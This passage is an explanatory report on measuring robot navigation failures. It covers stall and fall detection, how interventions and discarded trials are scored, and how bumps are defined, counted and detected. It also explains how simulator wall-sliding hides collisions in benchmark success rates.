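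DualVLN's fall rate on the H1 was 27.1% in this test and 12.3% in VLN-PE. The two tests used different buildings, controllers and definitions of a fall. Pham and colleagues count a fall if, for instance, the robot's body drops by at least half its height and stays down for two seconds, whereas VLN-PE counts a 15-degree sideways tilt. A fall rate from one test set-up therefore can't be carried over to another.

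### Detecting a stall on a physical robot

A simulator provides the robot's exact position, but a physical robot has to estimate its own, so a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2 metres is only as reliable as that estimate.

The simplest check compares each command with how far the wheels turned. Bigazzi and colleagues note that a robot told to go forward 25 centimetres may not move that far, because it can bump into something, slip or respond imprecisely. If an obstacle stops the wheels from turning, the wheel sensors show the mismatch at once. If the wheels keep spinning against the floor while the robot stays in place, the sensors still record the full 25 centimetres, and after eight such commands the recorded distance is two metres too long.

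The 2021 robot relied on its wheels in this way, so some of its 13 apparent wrong stops may have been hard failures in which the robot was stuck but seemed to have reached its goal.

A laser scanner or camera provides an independent check. If the wheels have turned but the walls are no closer, the robot is slipping. The software that Chen and colleagues used matches laser readings to a map to estimate the robot's position and the uncertainty of that estimate. Matching works poorly in open spaces with few features. Chen and colleagues count a robot as lost if its estimate is off by more than 2 metres or 45 degrees, and they report these episodes separately from timeouts.

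Even when the robot isn't lost, the error in its estimated position can exceed a stuck threshold. In simulation, the best program's position error averaged 0.31 metres. A constant error does no harm, because a stationary robot still appears stationary. But an estimate that jumps around could make a wedged robot seem to be moving.

Chen and colleagues also say that poor localization can cause a robot to get stuck. Their program takes account of how certain the robot's position is, and it timed out in 0.1% of episodes, against 15.2% for a similar program that doesn't. Something other than localization probably accounts for much of the difference, because when they removed either of two localization features from their program, it got lost seven to ten times as often but still timed out in no more than 0.1% of episodes.

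Wheel sensors and lasers won't flag a robot that drives back and forth between two rooms, because it is moving. To catch this, testers need a progress timer, which restarts whenever the robot gets a set distance closer to its goal and raises an alarm if it runs out. If they measure that distance in a straight line, the timer can raise false alarms, because a robot may have to move away from its goal to get around a long wall. Measuring along the route avoids this but requires a map.

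The tester also needs a record of the commands to tell a wedged robot from a waiting one. A robot that keeps sending "forward" without moving is blocked or slipping, while one that sends no movement commands is waiting or has no plan. In the invented run, that record would distinguish the 60 seconds between the chairs from the 60 seconds at the door.

### Takeovers, emergency stops and discarded trials

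A supervisor can intervene at any moment in a physical test, and testers score interventions differently. *NavWAM* counted a safety stop as a collision, Chua and colleagues listed it separately, and *WildOS* let a run continue after the operator had helped. By the 2021 definition, an intervention is a hard failure only if the robot was already stuck, so a hard failure rate is incomplete without the number of interventions.

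*Embodied-Navigator* has one of the clearest protocols. The testers gave a four-legged robot 20 written instructions, 16 indoors and four outdoors, with routes of about 9 to 45 metres. They ran each of three programs five times on every instruction, for 100 valid trials per program. A trial failed if the program took more than 5 seconds to answer a request for a decision, or if the robot took more than 30 seconds to carry out the resulting movement. A wrong stop or a safety takeover also counted as a failure.

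A robot wedged against a chair would fail this test within about half a minute. A robot would also fail if its program ran on a distant server and responded too slowly, and a customer would probably agree that it had failed. But a robot that kept completing short, pointless movements would not fail under either limit.

The three programs succeeded in 60, 53 and 49 of their 100 trials. These totals don't separate time limits, takeovers and wrong stops, so they can't be used to calculate hard failure rates.

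The testers may repeat a trial only if the equipment fails for reasons unrelated to navigation, but applying this rule still requires some judgement. If a leg motor breaks on open floor, the trial is invalid. If the motor overheats because the robot has been pushing against a desk, the logs will show a hardware fault, but the trial should count as a failure under this rule because navigation caused the fault.

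A looser rule can change the result considerably. Suppose 20 of 100 trials end in hard failure, and the tester blames eight of those failures on slipping wheels and throws those trials out. The rate falls from 20% to 13% (12 of 92), although the robot is no better. Repeating the eight trials doesn't correct this. If the repeats fail at the original 20% rate, they add 1.6 failures on average, which brings the rate to only 13.6%. A reader can detect the problem only if the tester publishes how many trials were invalid and why.

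Testers can also remove difficult trials before the test. Pham and colleagues had a simulated robot walk each proposed route and replaced the routes it couldn't complete stably, much as the VLN-PE group left out stairs. This makes sense for comparing programs on routes that a robot can physically manage. In an ordinary building, where nobody has checked the routes, the same robots would probably fall and get stuck more often.

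## Bump: what counts as contact and how it is recorded

A bump is contact with something the robot should have avoided. Whether two objects touched should be easier to agree on than whether a robot is stuck, but some testers also use "collision" for near misses, operators' safety stops and passing too close to a person. Recording bumps is also a problem on real robots, because many can sense contact only on a front bumper, if at all.

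### Near misses, pushed doors and people who walk into robots

In a near miss, the robot almost touches something, or avoids it only by braking or swerving at the last moment. One way to measure this is the time to collision, which Francis and colleagues recommend. It is the time until the robot and a person would meet if both kept moving in a straight line. If a robot moving at 0.5 metres a second is 3 metres from a person walking towards it at 1 metre a second, the time to collision is two seconds.

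A robot can also intrude on someone's personal space without any risk of contact, for instance by parking half a metre from an occupied desk. Researchers often use two distances from the study of how people share space: 0.45 metres for "intimate" distance and 1.2 metres for "personal" distance.

Some contact is deliberate. In *LIVIN*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) built digital copies of 30 lived-in homes and gave a simulated humanoid tasks such as pushing an obstruction aside to clear a passage. The same kind of task can also include accidental contact, as in one example where the robot touched something while reaching for a cup, before it had a firm grip. Testers need to decide in advance what the robot may touch and with which part of its body. For example, a robot may push a door open with its arm, but it's a bump if its base then scrapes the door frame.

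Which contacts are acceptable also depends on the setting. Francis and colleagues suggest that a factory robot might be allowed to bump the guardrail around its workspace, whereas a robot in a home or office should generally avoid marking the walls.

The hardest case is a person who walks into the robot. It seems unfair to count this as a bump if the robot had been standing in plain view for a minute. But if the robot had just stopped suddenly in front of the person, it caused the contact even though it wasn't moving. Francis and colleagues' safety principle covers robots whose behaviour leads people to injure themselves. It seems best to record every contact where a person walks into the robot under a separate heading, and to note what the robot did in the few seconds before, so that readers can include or exclude it.

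### Distances and safety stops counted as collisions

Pokle, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated robot with a forward-facing lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser, in *Deep Local Trajectory Replanning and Control for Robot Navigation*. They counted a "collision or near collision" whenever the lidar detected an obstacle less than 0.3 metres away, a pedestrian collision at under 0.5 metres, and a violation of personal space at under 1.2 metres. In one set of 100 runs, a standard navigation program had one pedestrian collision but no collisions or near collisions. The pedestrian was either between 0.3 and 0.5 metres away, or beside or behind the robot, where the lidar couldn't detect them.

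Gong and colleagues define their "collision count" as the average number of times per episode that the robot comes within 0.45 metres of a person, and use it as a stand-in for the risk of physical collision. Their program scored 16, against 21 for an earlier one, but in the text they give these figures as 16% and 21%. A count of 16 intrusions per episode is a hundred times as high as 16%, or 0.16 per episode.

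Their other results suggest that 16 is more likely to be a percentage of episodes or a count of simulation steps than a count of separate intrusions. The robot spent 4.4% of its time within 1.2 metres of a person, and no episode could last more than 120 seconds, so it spent at most 5.3 seconds per episode that close to anyone. Sixteen separate intrusions in that time would mean one every third of a second.

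The effect of a distance threshold also depends on whether the tester measures between centres or between surfaces. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, treat each simulated person as a disc with a radius of 0.3 metres. If the robot is a disc with a radius of 0.2 metres, the two touch when their centres are 0.5 metres apart. A threshold of 0.45 metres between centres would miss light contact. The same threshold between surfaces could record a bump even if the robot never came within 0.4 metres of anybody.

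Measures of personal space are no more consistent. Gong and colleagues' "social compliance" is the share of time the robot spends within 1.2 metres of a person, so lower is better. Van Der Meer and colleagues' "space compliance" is the share of the robot's path on which it stays more than 0.5 metres from everyone, so higher is better. Both papers abbreviate their measure to SC, although 4.4% is a good score in the first and 90.1% is a good score in the second.

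The *NavWAM* testers counted operators' safety stops as collisions, along with contact. There is a reasonable case for including the stops, since many of them probably prevented contact. Leaving them out could let a robot score better just because its operator was more cautious, but including them makes that robot look worse. Listing stops separately from contact avoids both problems.

They also gave each failed run only one label, for whichever problem dominated. In one failure, the robot turned too far left, probably because of wheel friction, then drifted off course and hit something. Either label, "drift" or "collision", would have been accurate.

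The successful runs had no such label, so we can't work out a bump rate. The best program had 19 successes, three failures by drift and two by collision. Its bump rate could be anywhere from 0%, if both collisions were safety stops and the robot touched nothing in the other 22 runs, to 100%, if it touched something in every run. The rate is presumably much closer to 0%, but we can't confirm that from the labels.

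### One graze in every run, or forty blows in one

Testers who agree on what a bump is can still count bumps in different units. Suppose two robots each attempt ten 100-metre runs, and every run takes the full six minutes allowed. Robot A brushes against a wall once per run, for two seconds each time. Robot B touches nothing in nine runs. In the tenth, it tries to force its way through a gap that is too narrow, hits the same cabinet 40 times for a quarter of a second each time, and covers only 20 metres before time runs out.

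Both robots receive two movement commands a second. A collision step is a command during which the robot touches an obstacle, and a collision event is an unbroken run of such steps. Each of robot A's grazes lasts four steps, and each of robot B's blows fits within one.

| Unit | Robot A | Robot B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump rate (share of runs with a bump) | 100% | 10% | B |
| Collision events per run, average | 1 | 4 | A |
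| Collision events per run, median | 1 | 0 | B |
| Collision steps, total | 40 | 40 | neither |
| Contact time, total | 20 s | 10 s | B |
| Collision events per kilometre | 10 | 43 | A |
| Collision events per hour | 10 | 40 | A |

A tester could make either robot look better by choosing the unit. The bump rate is good for detecting that robot A routinely passes too close to walls, which a wider safety margin might fix. Robot B doesn't change its behaviour after hitting something, and its bump rate of 10% doesn't show this. Reporting the bump rate together with the total number of events would reveal both problems.

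The number of events also depends on when one ends and the next begins. If robot B had leaned on the cabinet for 40 steps without backing off, that would have counted as one event instead of 40. Testers can set a rule, such as requiring a full second without contact before a new event begins.

Xu and colleagues found something like robot B in simulation. They had three programs steer a humanoid along 45 routes and counted collision events. OmniNav averaged 80.6 events and sometimes got stuck against an obstacle, repeating similar motions. DualVLN was better at getting free and averaged 42.1. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra averaged 55.4 but reached the goal far more often than the other two. The average doesn't show whether OmniNav's collisions were spread evenly across its runs or mostly happened in a few. Francis and colleagues recommend publishing a histogram or something similar,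 particularly for safety measures, because averages hide outliers.

The term "collision rate" has two meanings. Francis and colleagues use it for the average number of collisions per run, which has no upper limit. *TANGO* uses it for the share of episodes with at least one collision, which is the same as the bump rate and can't exceed 100%.

*TANGO* reports that share only in simulation, where its humanoid collided in 9.9% of episodes in cluttered rooms. For the physical robot, it reports the average number of collisions per trial and notes that this is a different measure. The averages were 0.40 on short routes, 1.07 on long routes and 0.73 on routes with a difficult obstacle. Each setting had 15 trials, so the totals were 6, 16 and 11 collisions.

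These totals can't be converted into bump rates. The six collisions on short routes could all have happened in one trial or in six different ones, so the bump rate was between 7% and 40%. On long routes it could have been from 7% to 100%. Readers therefore can't tell whether the robot's bump rate was higher in the real world than in simulation.

The long routes also gave the robot more opportunity to hit something, since they were about 30 metres long, compared with 10 metres for the short ones. The robot had well over twice as many collisions per trial on the long routes, but if it covered the full distance in every trial, it had 3.6 collisions per 100 metres on the long routes and 4 on the short ones. The true rates may be higher, because the robot failed in three of the short trials and seven of the long ones and may have stopped early in some of them.

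Dividing the number of events by distance can reverse a ranking. Pokle and colleagues ran their own program and the standard one 50 times each in a simulated laboratory, and published total events, distance and time.

| Program | Reached the goal | Collisions or near collisions | Distance | Time | Events per km | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66% | 12 | 276 m | 25.2 min | 43 | 29 |
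| Pokle and colleagues | 84% | 16 | 504 m | 39.4 min | 32 | 24 |

The standard program had fewer events in total, but it drove little more than half as far. The rate per kilometre is probably more useful to a building manager who wants a certain number of deliveries made. The rate per run is better for comparing programs on identical routes, as long as the runs don't end early.

The test location matters at least as much. Across all three programs in the *NavWAM* trials, testers labelled eight of the 24 office runs as collisions and none of the 12 hallway runs.

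### Detecting contact on a physical robot

A simulator can check for contact at every step, but on a physical robot the tester has to choose a detection method, and every method misses some contacts.

| Method | What it detects well | What it tends to miss | What can set it off wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper switch | a firm push on the bumper | very light touches, and contact anywhere else | a door threshold, or a jolt |
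| Motor current | steady pushing against something heavy | brief scrapes, and objects that move easily | ramps, thick carpet, a heavy load |
| Accelerometer | a sudden knock | slow or gentle contact | gaps between tiles, hard braking |
| Force sensor or pressure-sensitive skin | contact on the part it covers | contact on uncovered parts | the robot's own movement, or a shifting load |
| Lidar distance | objects approaching at the height of the beam | objects above or below the beam, and glass | a near miss |
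| Video review | what the robot touched, and in what circumstances | contact that is out of view, or too slight to make out | a narrow gap that looks like contact |
| Human observer | sounds, context and people's reactions | the far side of the robot, and brief contact late in a long day | the observer's expectations |

Testers can also infer contact when a robot fails to move as commanded, though that method has problems of its own.

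A robot's speed affects which method works. If a robot as slow as the 2021 one leans gently against a desk, the jolt may be smaller than that from crossing a gap between floor tiles, so an accelerometer would have been a poor choice for that test. A force sensor would be better, and would also measure how hard the robot pushed, which matters for judging injuries.

Many lidar units can't measure anything closer than 10 or 20 centimetres, so the reading may disappear just as the robot touches the object. Reflections from some materials can also cause errors. Pokle and colleagues found such errors in early trials on a physical robot, and their simulation hadn't included them.

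Most sensors cover only a small part of the robot. Small round research bases, such as the TurtleBot 4, typically have a bumper around the front half, a few centimetres above the floor, so they can reverse into a chair without pressing the bumper. Larger warehouse and hospital vehicles often have laser scanners at ankle or shin height, which detect table legs but not tabletops. Four-legged and humanoid robots usually have no bumper at all.

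Cameras also have blind spots. Van Der Meer and colleagues also ran their program on a Loomo, a two-wheeled robot with a depth camera that covers about 60 degrees. A tester who used that camera to record bumps would miss nearly everything that touched the robot's sides or back.

Contact well above the floor is therefore easy to miss. On the 2021 robot, the seat of a chair or a low shelf could hit the camera's support without pressing anything on the base. An arm that extends past the base can sweep a cup off a table. On a humanoid, the elbows and shoulders are often the widest parts, and a forward-facing camera doesn't show them brushing a door frame outside its field of view. Contact near the floor can also be missed, because a loose cable can pass under a bumper and wrap around a wheel, and the motor current may not rise until the cable pulls tight.

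Video from outside the robot helps with this. The *NavWAM* testers instead assigned their labels from the robot's own video and its recorded commands. Together, these can show when the robot is pushing against something without moving. But if the robot's side scrapes a cupboard and the robot keeps going, neither record may show it.

Missed contact affects the two robots in the earlier example very differently. If a detector catches each event with probability $q$, independently of the others, and a run includes $k$ events, the chance of recording at least one is

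$$1 - (1-q)^k .$$

Robot A has one event per run, so a detector that catches half of all events has a 50% chance of recording each run as clean. Robot A's measured bump rate therefore falls from 100% to about 50%. Robot B has 40 events in its bad run, so the detector is almost certain to catch at least one, and the measured bump rate stays at 10%. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because grazes are harder to detect than blows.

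Testers can estimate $q$ before the test by touching the robot with a foam block at, say, 50 marked points and counting how many touches the system records. Ideally they would use at least two methods with different blind spots, such as a bumper and an external camera, and check a sample of runs in which neither recorded a contact.

### People, robots and furniture

Nudging a wastepaper basket and running over somebody's foot each count as one bump. Francis and colleagues recommend counting wall collisions, agent collisions and human collisions as well as the total. Agents include both people and other robots, so every human collision is also an agent collision. If a robot has 12 collisions in total, including five wall collisions, three agent collisions and two human collisions, then one was with another robot and four were with something else, such as furniture. In an office or a home,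 furniture should probably have its own category.

Van Der Meer and colleagues' simulated tests show how much information a combined figure can omit. Each run ended in success, a timeout, a collision with a person or a collision with an obstacle. The table compares two of the programs they tested. V-E2E works directly from lidar readings and has no separate information about people, while DIR-SAFE receives estimates of people's positions and speeds.

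| Program | Hit a person | Hit an obstacle | Any collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-E2E | 0.2% | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| DIR-SAFE | 1.1% | 4.5% | 5.6% |

DIR-SAFE collided less than half as often overall but hit people more than five times as often. Which one is better depends on how much worse it is to hit a person. If a collision with a person counts as $w$ collisions with an obstacle, the two programs are equally bad when

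$$12.6 + 0.2w = 4.5 + 1.1w ,$$

which gives $w = 9$. In training their own programs, Van Der Meer and colleagues set the penalty for hitting a person at ten times the penalty for hitting an obstacle, which would put V-E2E very slightly ahead. Many people would choose a much higher ratio. The percentages for people are small, though, so a few runs could change the comparison. V-E2E may also have hit fewer people partly because one run in eight had already ended against an obstacle.

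The collision categories also need definitions. In another test, Van Der Meer and colleagues replaced the fixed obstacles with stationary simulated people so that they could include programs designed to avoid only people, but they still counted hitting one as an obstacle collision. A program called SARL hit no moving people in that test but had an obstacle collision in 20% of runs. In a real building, hitting someone who is standing still should count as hitting a person.

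Collisions with people also depend on how well the people avoid the robot. In Van Der Meer and colleagues' tests, simulated pedestrians could detect the robot and move out of its way. Francis and colleagues describe several cases in real laboratories where robots with a good record around their developers collided with visitors, probably because the developers had unconsciously learned to keep their distance. A low rate of human contact therefore means little unless the tester reports who was present and how often the robot met them, since any robot would have a rate of zero in an empty corridor.

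### The minimum to report

For readers to compare a bump rate with another one, they need at least the following:

- The definition of a bump, including how the testers treated deliberate contact, people walking into the robot and operators' safety stops. If they used a distance instead of contact, they should give the threshold and the points they measured between.
- The method of detection, and the parts of the robot it covered.
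- The number of runs, whether the figure includes hard failures, and whether a run ended at the first bump.
- The number of runs with a bump and the total number of bumps, with the rule for separating one bump from the next.
- Separate counts for people, other robots, furniture and walls.
- The total distance and time, the type of place, and roughly how many people the robot met and whether they were used to it.

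These details fit in a short paragraph, as in this invented example: "In 50 runs in a working office (1.1 km, 3.2 hours, about 60 encounters with staff who had not seen the robot before), the robot touched something in nine runs, for a bump rate of 18%. There were 21 bumps: 14 with furniture, six with walls and one with a person's foot. We counted any unintended contact, including people walking into the robot, and started a new bump after one second without contact. We detected contact using the front bumper and video from two external cameras, which together covered the whole robot except its underside. Runs continued after a bump, and the figures include hard failures. Operators stopped the robot three times to prevent contact, and we did not count these stops as bumps."

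## How often successful runs include a collision, and what simulators hide

A robot can have both a high success rate and a high bump rate because success usually depends only on how a run ends, even if the robot touches something on the way.

How often successful runs include a collision depends partly on what contact does to the robot. A robot may scrape past an obstacle and continue unhindered, but it may never reach its goal if its bumper cuts the motors. In a simulator, the tester chooses how much contact hinders the robot, using a setting that many papers don't mention.

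In the 2021 office test, about half of the 30 successful runs included a bump, but the test used only one robot in one building. The larger counts come from simulation.

### Sliding along simulated walls

Suppose a simulated robot touching a wall is commanded to drive forward 0.25 metres at an angle of 30 degrees to the wall. It glides about 0.22 metres along the wall if sliding is on, but stays where it is if the simulator blocks the move instead. Sliding comes from video games, where it makes a character easier to steer.

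In 2020, Kadian and colleagues showed how much this setting could distort a test. They repeated their 405 physical runs in the simulated copy of the test room, for 810 runs in total. To measure how well the nine programs' simulated scores predicted their real ones, they calculated a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the real scores rise exactly in line with the simulated ones and 0 if there is no such relationship.

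For success rate, the correlation was only 0.18, since nearly every program scored close to 100% in simulation. Kadian and colleagues found that programs had learned to exploit sliding to cut corners. Sliding also inflated their SPL. The simulator measured each movement as a straight line from start to finish, so when a robot slid around a corner, the measured path went through the wall and was shorter than the path the robot took.

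They then tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no random error, which raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and for SPL from 0.603 to 0.875. The original settings had no random error either, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding.

With only nine programs, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97 by the standard formula. The group also chose the best settings using the same nine programs, which tends to make the correlation higher than it would be on new programs.

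The physical results show less clearly that *training* with sliding does harm. Kadian and colleagues write that programs that exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world. But the three programs they trained with sliding had an SPL of 0.58 to 0.64 on the real robot, while the six they trained without it ranged from 0.33 to 0.74 and averaged 0.55. The comparison is imperfect because the six had also trained with random movement errors, and the room contained only large boxes. In simulated homes and offices, which are more cluttered, switching off sliding lowered the SPL of the first three programs by 0.24 to 0.31 and that of the other six by 0.09 to 0.25.

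Even in the physical test, a robot could collide on 40 of its 200 allowed commands and still succeed. The cap of 40 collisions was there to protect the robot, and contact up to that limit didn't count against the program.

### The setting after 2020

Some testers soon switched sliding off, including in the object-finding task in *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) and in that year's Habitat Challenge, a public contest. *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020), written by an entrant, says this was done because a real robot would bump into the obstacle and stop.

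But sliding remained on by default in Habitat. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, checked the published code of six navigation programs and found that five switched sliding off. The exception was FGPrompt, which uses a small image-processing network to find the place shown in a photograph. Its published success rate was 92%, close to the 94% of DEBiT, a much larger program that was first trained to compare pairs of images.

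Monaci and colleagues then trained both kinds of program themselves, under matching conditions.

| Training | Testing | Success, small network as in FGPrompt | Success, DEBiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| with sliding | with sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| without sliding | without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| with sliding | without sliding | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| with sliding, then more training without | without sliding | 65.7% | 79.6% |

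The programs are 7 percentage points apart with sliding and 50 points apart without it, so the near-tie in the published results was mostly due to the simulator setting.

Programs trained with sliding and tested without it mostly failed by getting stuck and running out of time, often far from the goal. Sliding had hidden these hard failures. Even so, the small network did better in the test without sliding if it had first trained with sliding. Monaci and colleagues suggest that a network that can't slide early in training keeps getting stuck and seldom sees the goal, so it never learns to recognize it. Sliding may therefore be useful in training, as long as the final test doesn't allow it.

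*End-to-End Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2024) reports an even larger relative drop. Goetting, Singh and Loquercio used a general-purpose model that interprets images and text to steer a simulated robot towards household objects. The robot succeeded in 50.4% of episodes with sliding and 12.9% without, and they concluded that it would probably hit obstacles in the real world.

Of the two standard collections of routes for tests with written directions, R2R-CE allows sliding and RxR-CE doesn't. *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022) describes RxR-CE as much harder because, without sliding, robots easily get stuck against obstacles.

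### Six programs, with and without sliding

In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) give the most detailed evidence on contact in successful runs. They ran six published programs on all 1,839 R2R-CE episodes set in buildings the programs had not trained in, once with sliding and once with blocking. Each episode allowed up to 500 commands and succeeded if the robot stopped within 3 metres of the goal.

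In their test, called VLN-SAFE, the simulator keeps the robot on a navigation mesh, a map of the floor area where its body fits. Let $p$ be the robot's position before a forward command, $p^\star$ the position it should reach and $p'$ the position it does reach. The simulator records contact if

$$\lVert p' - p \rVert^2 + 10^{-5} < \lVert p^\star - p \rVert^2 ,$$

with distances in metres. In words, the robot moved less far than its command required. Turning never counts as contact.

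This test is sensitive enough to count a long, light scrape as contact, as well as a head-on collision. If a robot already touching a flat wall tries to drive 0.25 metres forward, the test registers contact at any angle to the wall above about 0.7 degrees.

The main measure is the dirty-success rate, the share of successful episodes that included contact:

$$\text{DSR} = \frac{\text{successes with contact}}{\text{all successes}} .$$

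The fourth column of the table is the success rate multiplied by $1 - \text{DSR}$, which gives the share of all episodes in which the robot succeeded without touching anything. An episode counts as stuck if the robot received at least five forward commands in a row and moved less than 0.1 millimetres on each.

| Program | Success, sliding | Dirty-success rate, sliding | Success without contact, sliding | Success, blocking | Stuck, sliding | Stuck, blocking |
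|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 29.2% | 31.4% | 5.3% | 70.5% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 50.5% | 5.4% | 44.4% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% | 4.2% | 43.8% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 34.4% | 27.7% | 5.7% | 43.4% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 17.8% | 12.1% | 6.3% | 68.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 12.9% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 63.4% |

With sliding, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successes included contact. OmniNav had the highest success rate but ranks fourth if only successes without contact count. Newer programs do not have lower dirty-success rates than old ones. Seq2Seq and CMA, both from 2020, have rates close to those of ETP-R1 and ETPNav, which succeed about two to three times as often.

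In successful runs with contact, the robot typically first hit something well before it reached its goal. The median first contact came 32% to 46% of the way through, depending on the program. ETP-R1 averaged five collision steps in these runs, with a median of three. On the longer routes of RxR-CE, with sliding switched on for comparison, 79.1% of ETP-R1's successes included contact.

Blocking cut success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav lost more than half of its successes. Of the successes that had included contact, 44% to 91% became failures, compared with 11% to 42% of the successes without contact.

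That second range is puzzling because the setting should affect only runs in which the robot touches something. Some programs may choose partly at random, or a few contacts may have been too light to register, but Pham, Luong and Le don't give an explanation. Random differences would also turn some failures into successes, so they probably don't explain the overall fall.

The share of episodes in which the robot got stuck rose from 4.2–6.3% with sliding to 43.4–70.5% with blocking. Part of this rise comes from the definition of stuck, because a sliding robot nearly always moves a little and so rarely counts as stuck. Pham, Luong and Le caution against comparing the two settings on this measure. For some programs, they also recorded how often a robot ended up less than half a metre from where it had been 40 commands earlier. In the four programs with figures for both settings, this happened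 in 3.1% to 9.4% of episodes with sliding and 29.0% to 67.8% with blocking, so most of the rise seems to be real.

The dirty-success rate needs other figures beside it because it leaves out failures. StreamVLN's rate fell from 38.5% with sliding to 17.6% with blocking, as contact turned many dirty successes into failures. Its success rate halved, and the average share of its commands that met an obstacle rose from 6.8% to 41.4%.

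Neither setting matches a real robot exactly. A robot with a bumper that cuts its motors behaves much like a simulated one with blocking, while a heavier robot without a bumper may scrape along a wall and keep going. Blocking is the more cautious choice for a test, and Kadian and colleagues' results suggest it was also more accurate for their robot.

### Contact that a movement check misses

Some testers' software doesn't give them the simulator's own record of contact, so they infer contact from a failure to move. Pham, Luong and Le reproduced this method by counting contact only when a forward command moved the robot less than 0.1 millimetres. With sliding on, the method missed 77.7% to 87.6% of the episodes with contact. It gave ETP-R1 a dirty-success rate of 6.4% instead of 41.7%.

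This method misses so many collisions because a robot sliding along a flat wall moves less than 0.1 millimetres on a 0.25-metre command only if it faces the wall within about 0.02 degrees of head-on. At any other angle, it slides far enough to be counted as moving freely. The method probably works mainly when the robot has slid into a corner. A low collision rate from a simulated test therefore means little unless the tester reports both the sliding setting and the method of detection. Among the papers with standard results for this kind of test that Pham, Luong and Le surveyed, only three reported the sliding setting.

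Their measure is also limited because it counts contact with a navigation mesh rather than physical impacts. The simulator calculates no forces and the measure records neither speed nor damage, so brushing a curtain and running into a glass cabinet count the same. The mesh can also have edges where there is nothing visible to hit, which would inflate the contact rate, and it omits any object the scan missed, which would lower it. The tests included no moving people and no physical robot. The results are good evidence that success rates can hide frequent contact in simulation, but a building manager can't use them to predict how often a particular machine will hit a desk.

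### A second simulator, and programs that rarely touch anything

*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates with different software. The researchers placed one of 18 obstacles, ranging from a crawling baby to a rubbish bin, in simulated kitchens and set 625 tasks, such as driving from the fridge to the coffee machine. The simulator recorded whether the robot touched the obstacle.

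In tests of four vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, between 42% and 59% of each model's successful runs included contact. Telling one of the models to be careful didn't help. Its share stayed between 44% and 48% across five versions of the instruction, whether the instruction left out the obstacle or named it and told the robot to slow down and keep its distance.

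Two other methods had a much smaller share of successful runs that included contact. In PIVOT, a model picks the robot's next position from points marked on a camera image, and 10.5% to 22.2% of successes included contact. In VoxPoser, a model writes code that sets a clearance around the obstacle, and a route planner then works out the path. Its rate was 0.5% to 5.1%.

Because the methods use different camera views and controls, the gaps between them may have several causes, so Bae and colleagues compare models only within each method. The obstacles were also there to test avoidance, and an ordinary kitchen may offer fewer chances to hit something. But the VoxPoser results show that a robot can succeed often without much contact. The high collision rates in the other tests come from the programs and their settings, and are not inevitable for every navigation robot.

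### Counting any collision as a failure

There is an obvious reply to all this: make a run fail if the robot touches anything. The success rate would then include contact, and nobody would need a separate bump rate. Several tests already do this, including the BARN Challenge, an annual contest in which a small wheeled robot drives through a dense field of obstacles. Xiao, Xu and colleagues, in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, report on the 2026 contest. For each simulated run $i$, the score is

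$$s_i = S_i \times \frac{OT_i}{\text{clip}(AT_i,\; 2\,OT_i,\; 8\,OT_i)} ,$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if the robot reaches the goal without a collision and 0 otherwise. $AT_i$ is the time it took, and $OT_i$ is the time it would have needed at its top speed of 2 metres a second. "Clip" means that the scorer raises any time below $2\,OT_i$ to that value and lowers any time above $8\,OT_i$ to that one.

On a 10-metre route, $OT_i$ is 5 seconds. A run that reaches the goal without a collision scores 0.5 if it takes 10 seconds or less, 0.25 if it takes 20, and 0.125 if it takes 40 or more. A run scores 0 if the robot never reaches the goal or if it has a collision, even if it reaches the goal quickly.

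The final took place on three physical courses built from cardboard boxes, with gaps only a few centimetres wider than the robot. On each course, a team had one trial without fine-tuning and then five timed trials, of which the best three counted. The last column of the table counts every listed trial, including those that didn't affect the ranking.

| Team | Simulation score (maximum 0.5) | Successes that counted | Successes in all trials |
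|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 0.4975 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 18 |
| EW-Glab | 0.4880 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 18 |
| Team Robo | 0.4515 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 18 |
| UFAM + INDT | 0.4814 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 18 |

Merging the two measures prevents a team from winning by forcing its robot through the boxes, and it gives the organizers a single number for the ranking. Because every run with a collision counts as a failure, the bump rate can't exceed the failure rate, so a very good merged score also means a low bump rate. IN2BOT's simulation score of 0.4975 is an average over 500 runs. Even if every successful run earned the full 0.5, at most two runs could have failed, so its bump rate in simulation was at most 0.4%.

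The limit is far less useful when a robot often fails. IN2BOT failed in 11 of its 18 physical trials, so its bump rate and hard failure rate in those trials could each be anywhere from 0% to 61%.

Xiao and colleagues mark each failed trial with an X and give no cause, so a lost connection looks the same as a collision. EW-Glab has six of these marks on the third course. The team couldn't connect to its robot for most of that session because a nearby robot-racing contest caused wireless interference. UFAM + INDT has 18 failures after scoring 0.4814 in simulation, and the marks don't show whether its robot hit the boxes, stopped in front of them or never set off.

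A merged score can also be the same for robots that need different repairs. One of the models that Bae and colleagues tested reached its goal in 71.04% of tasks but did so without contact in only 37.92%. A robot that never touched anything and reached its goal in 37.92% of tasks would get the same merged score. The first needs to keep further from obstacles, while the second needs to get better at finding its goal.

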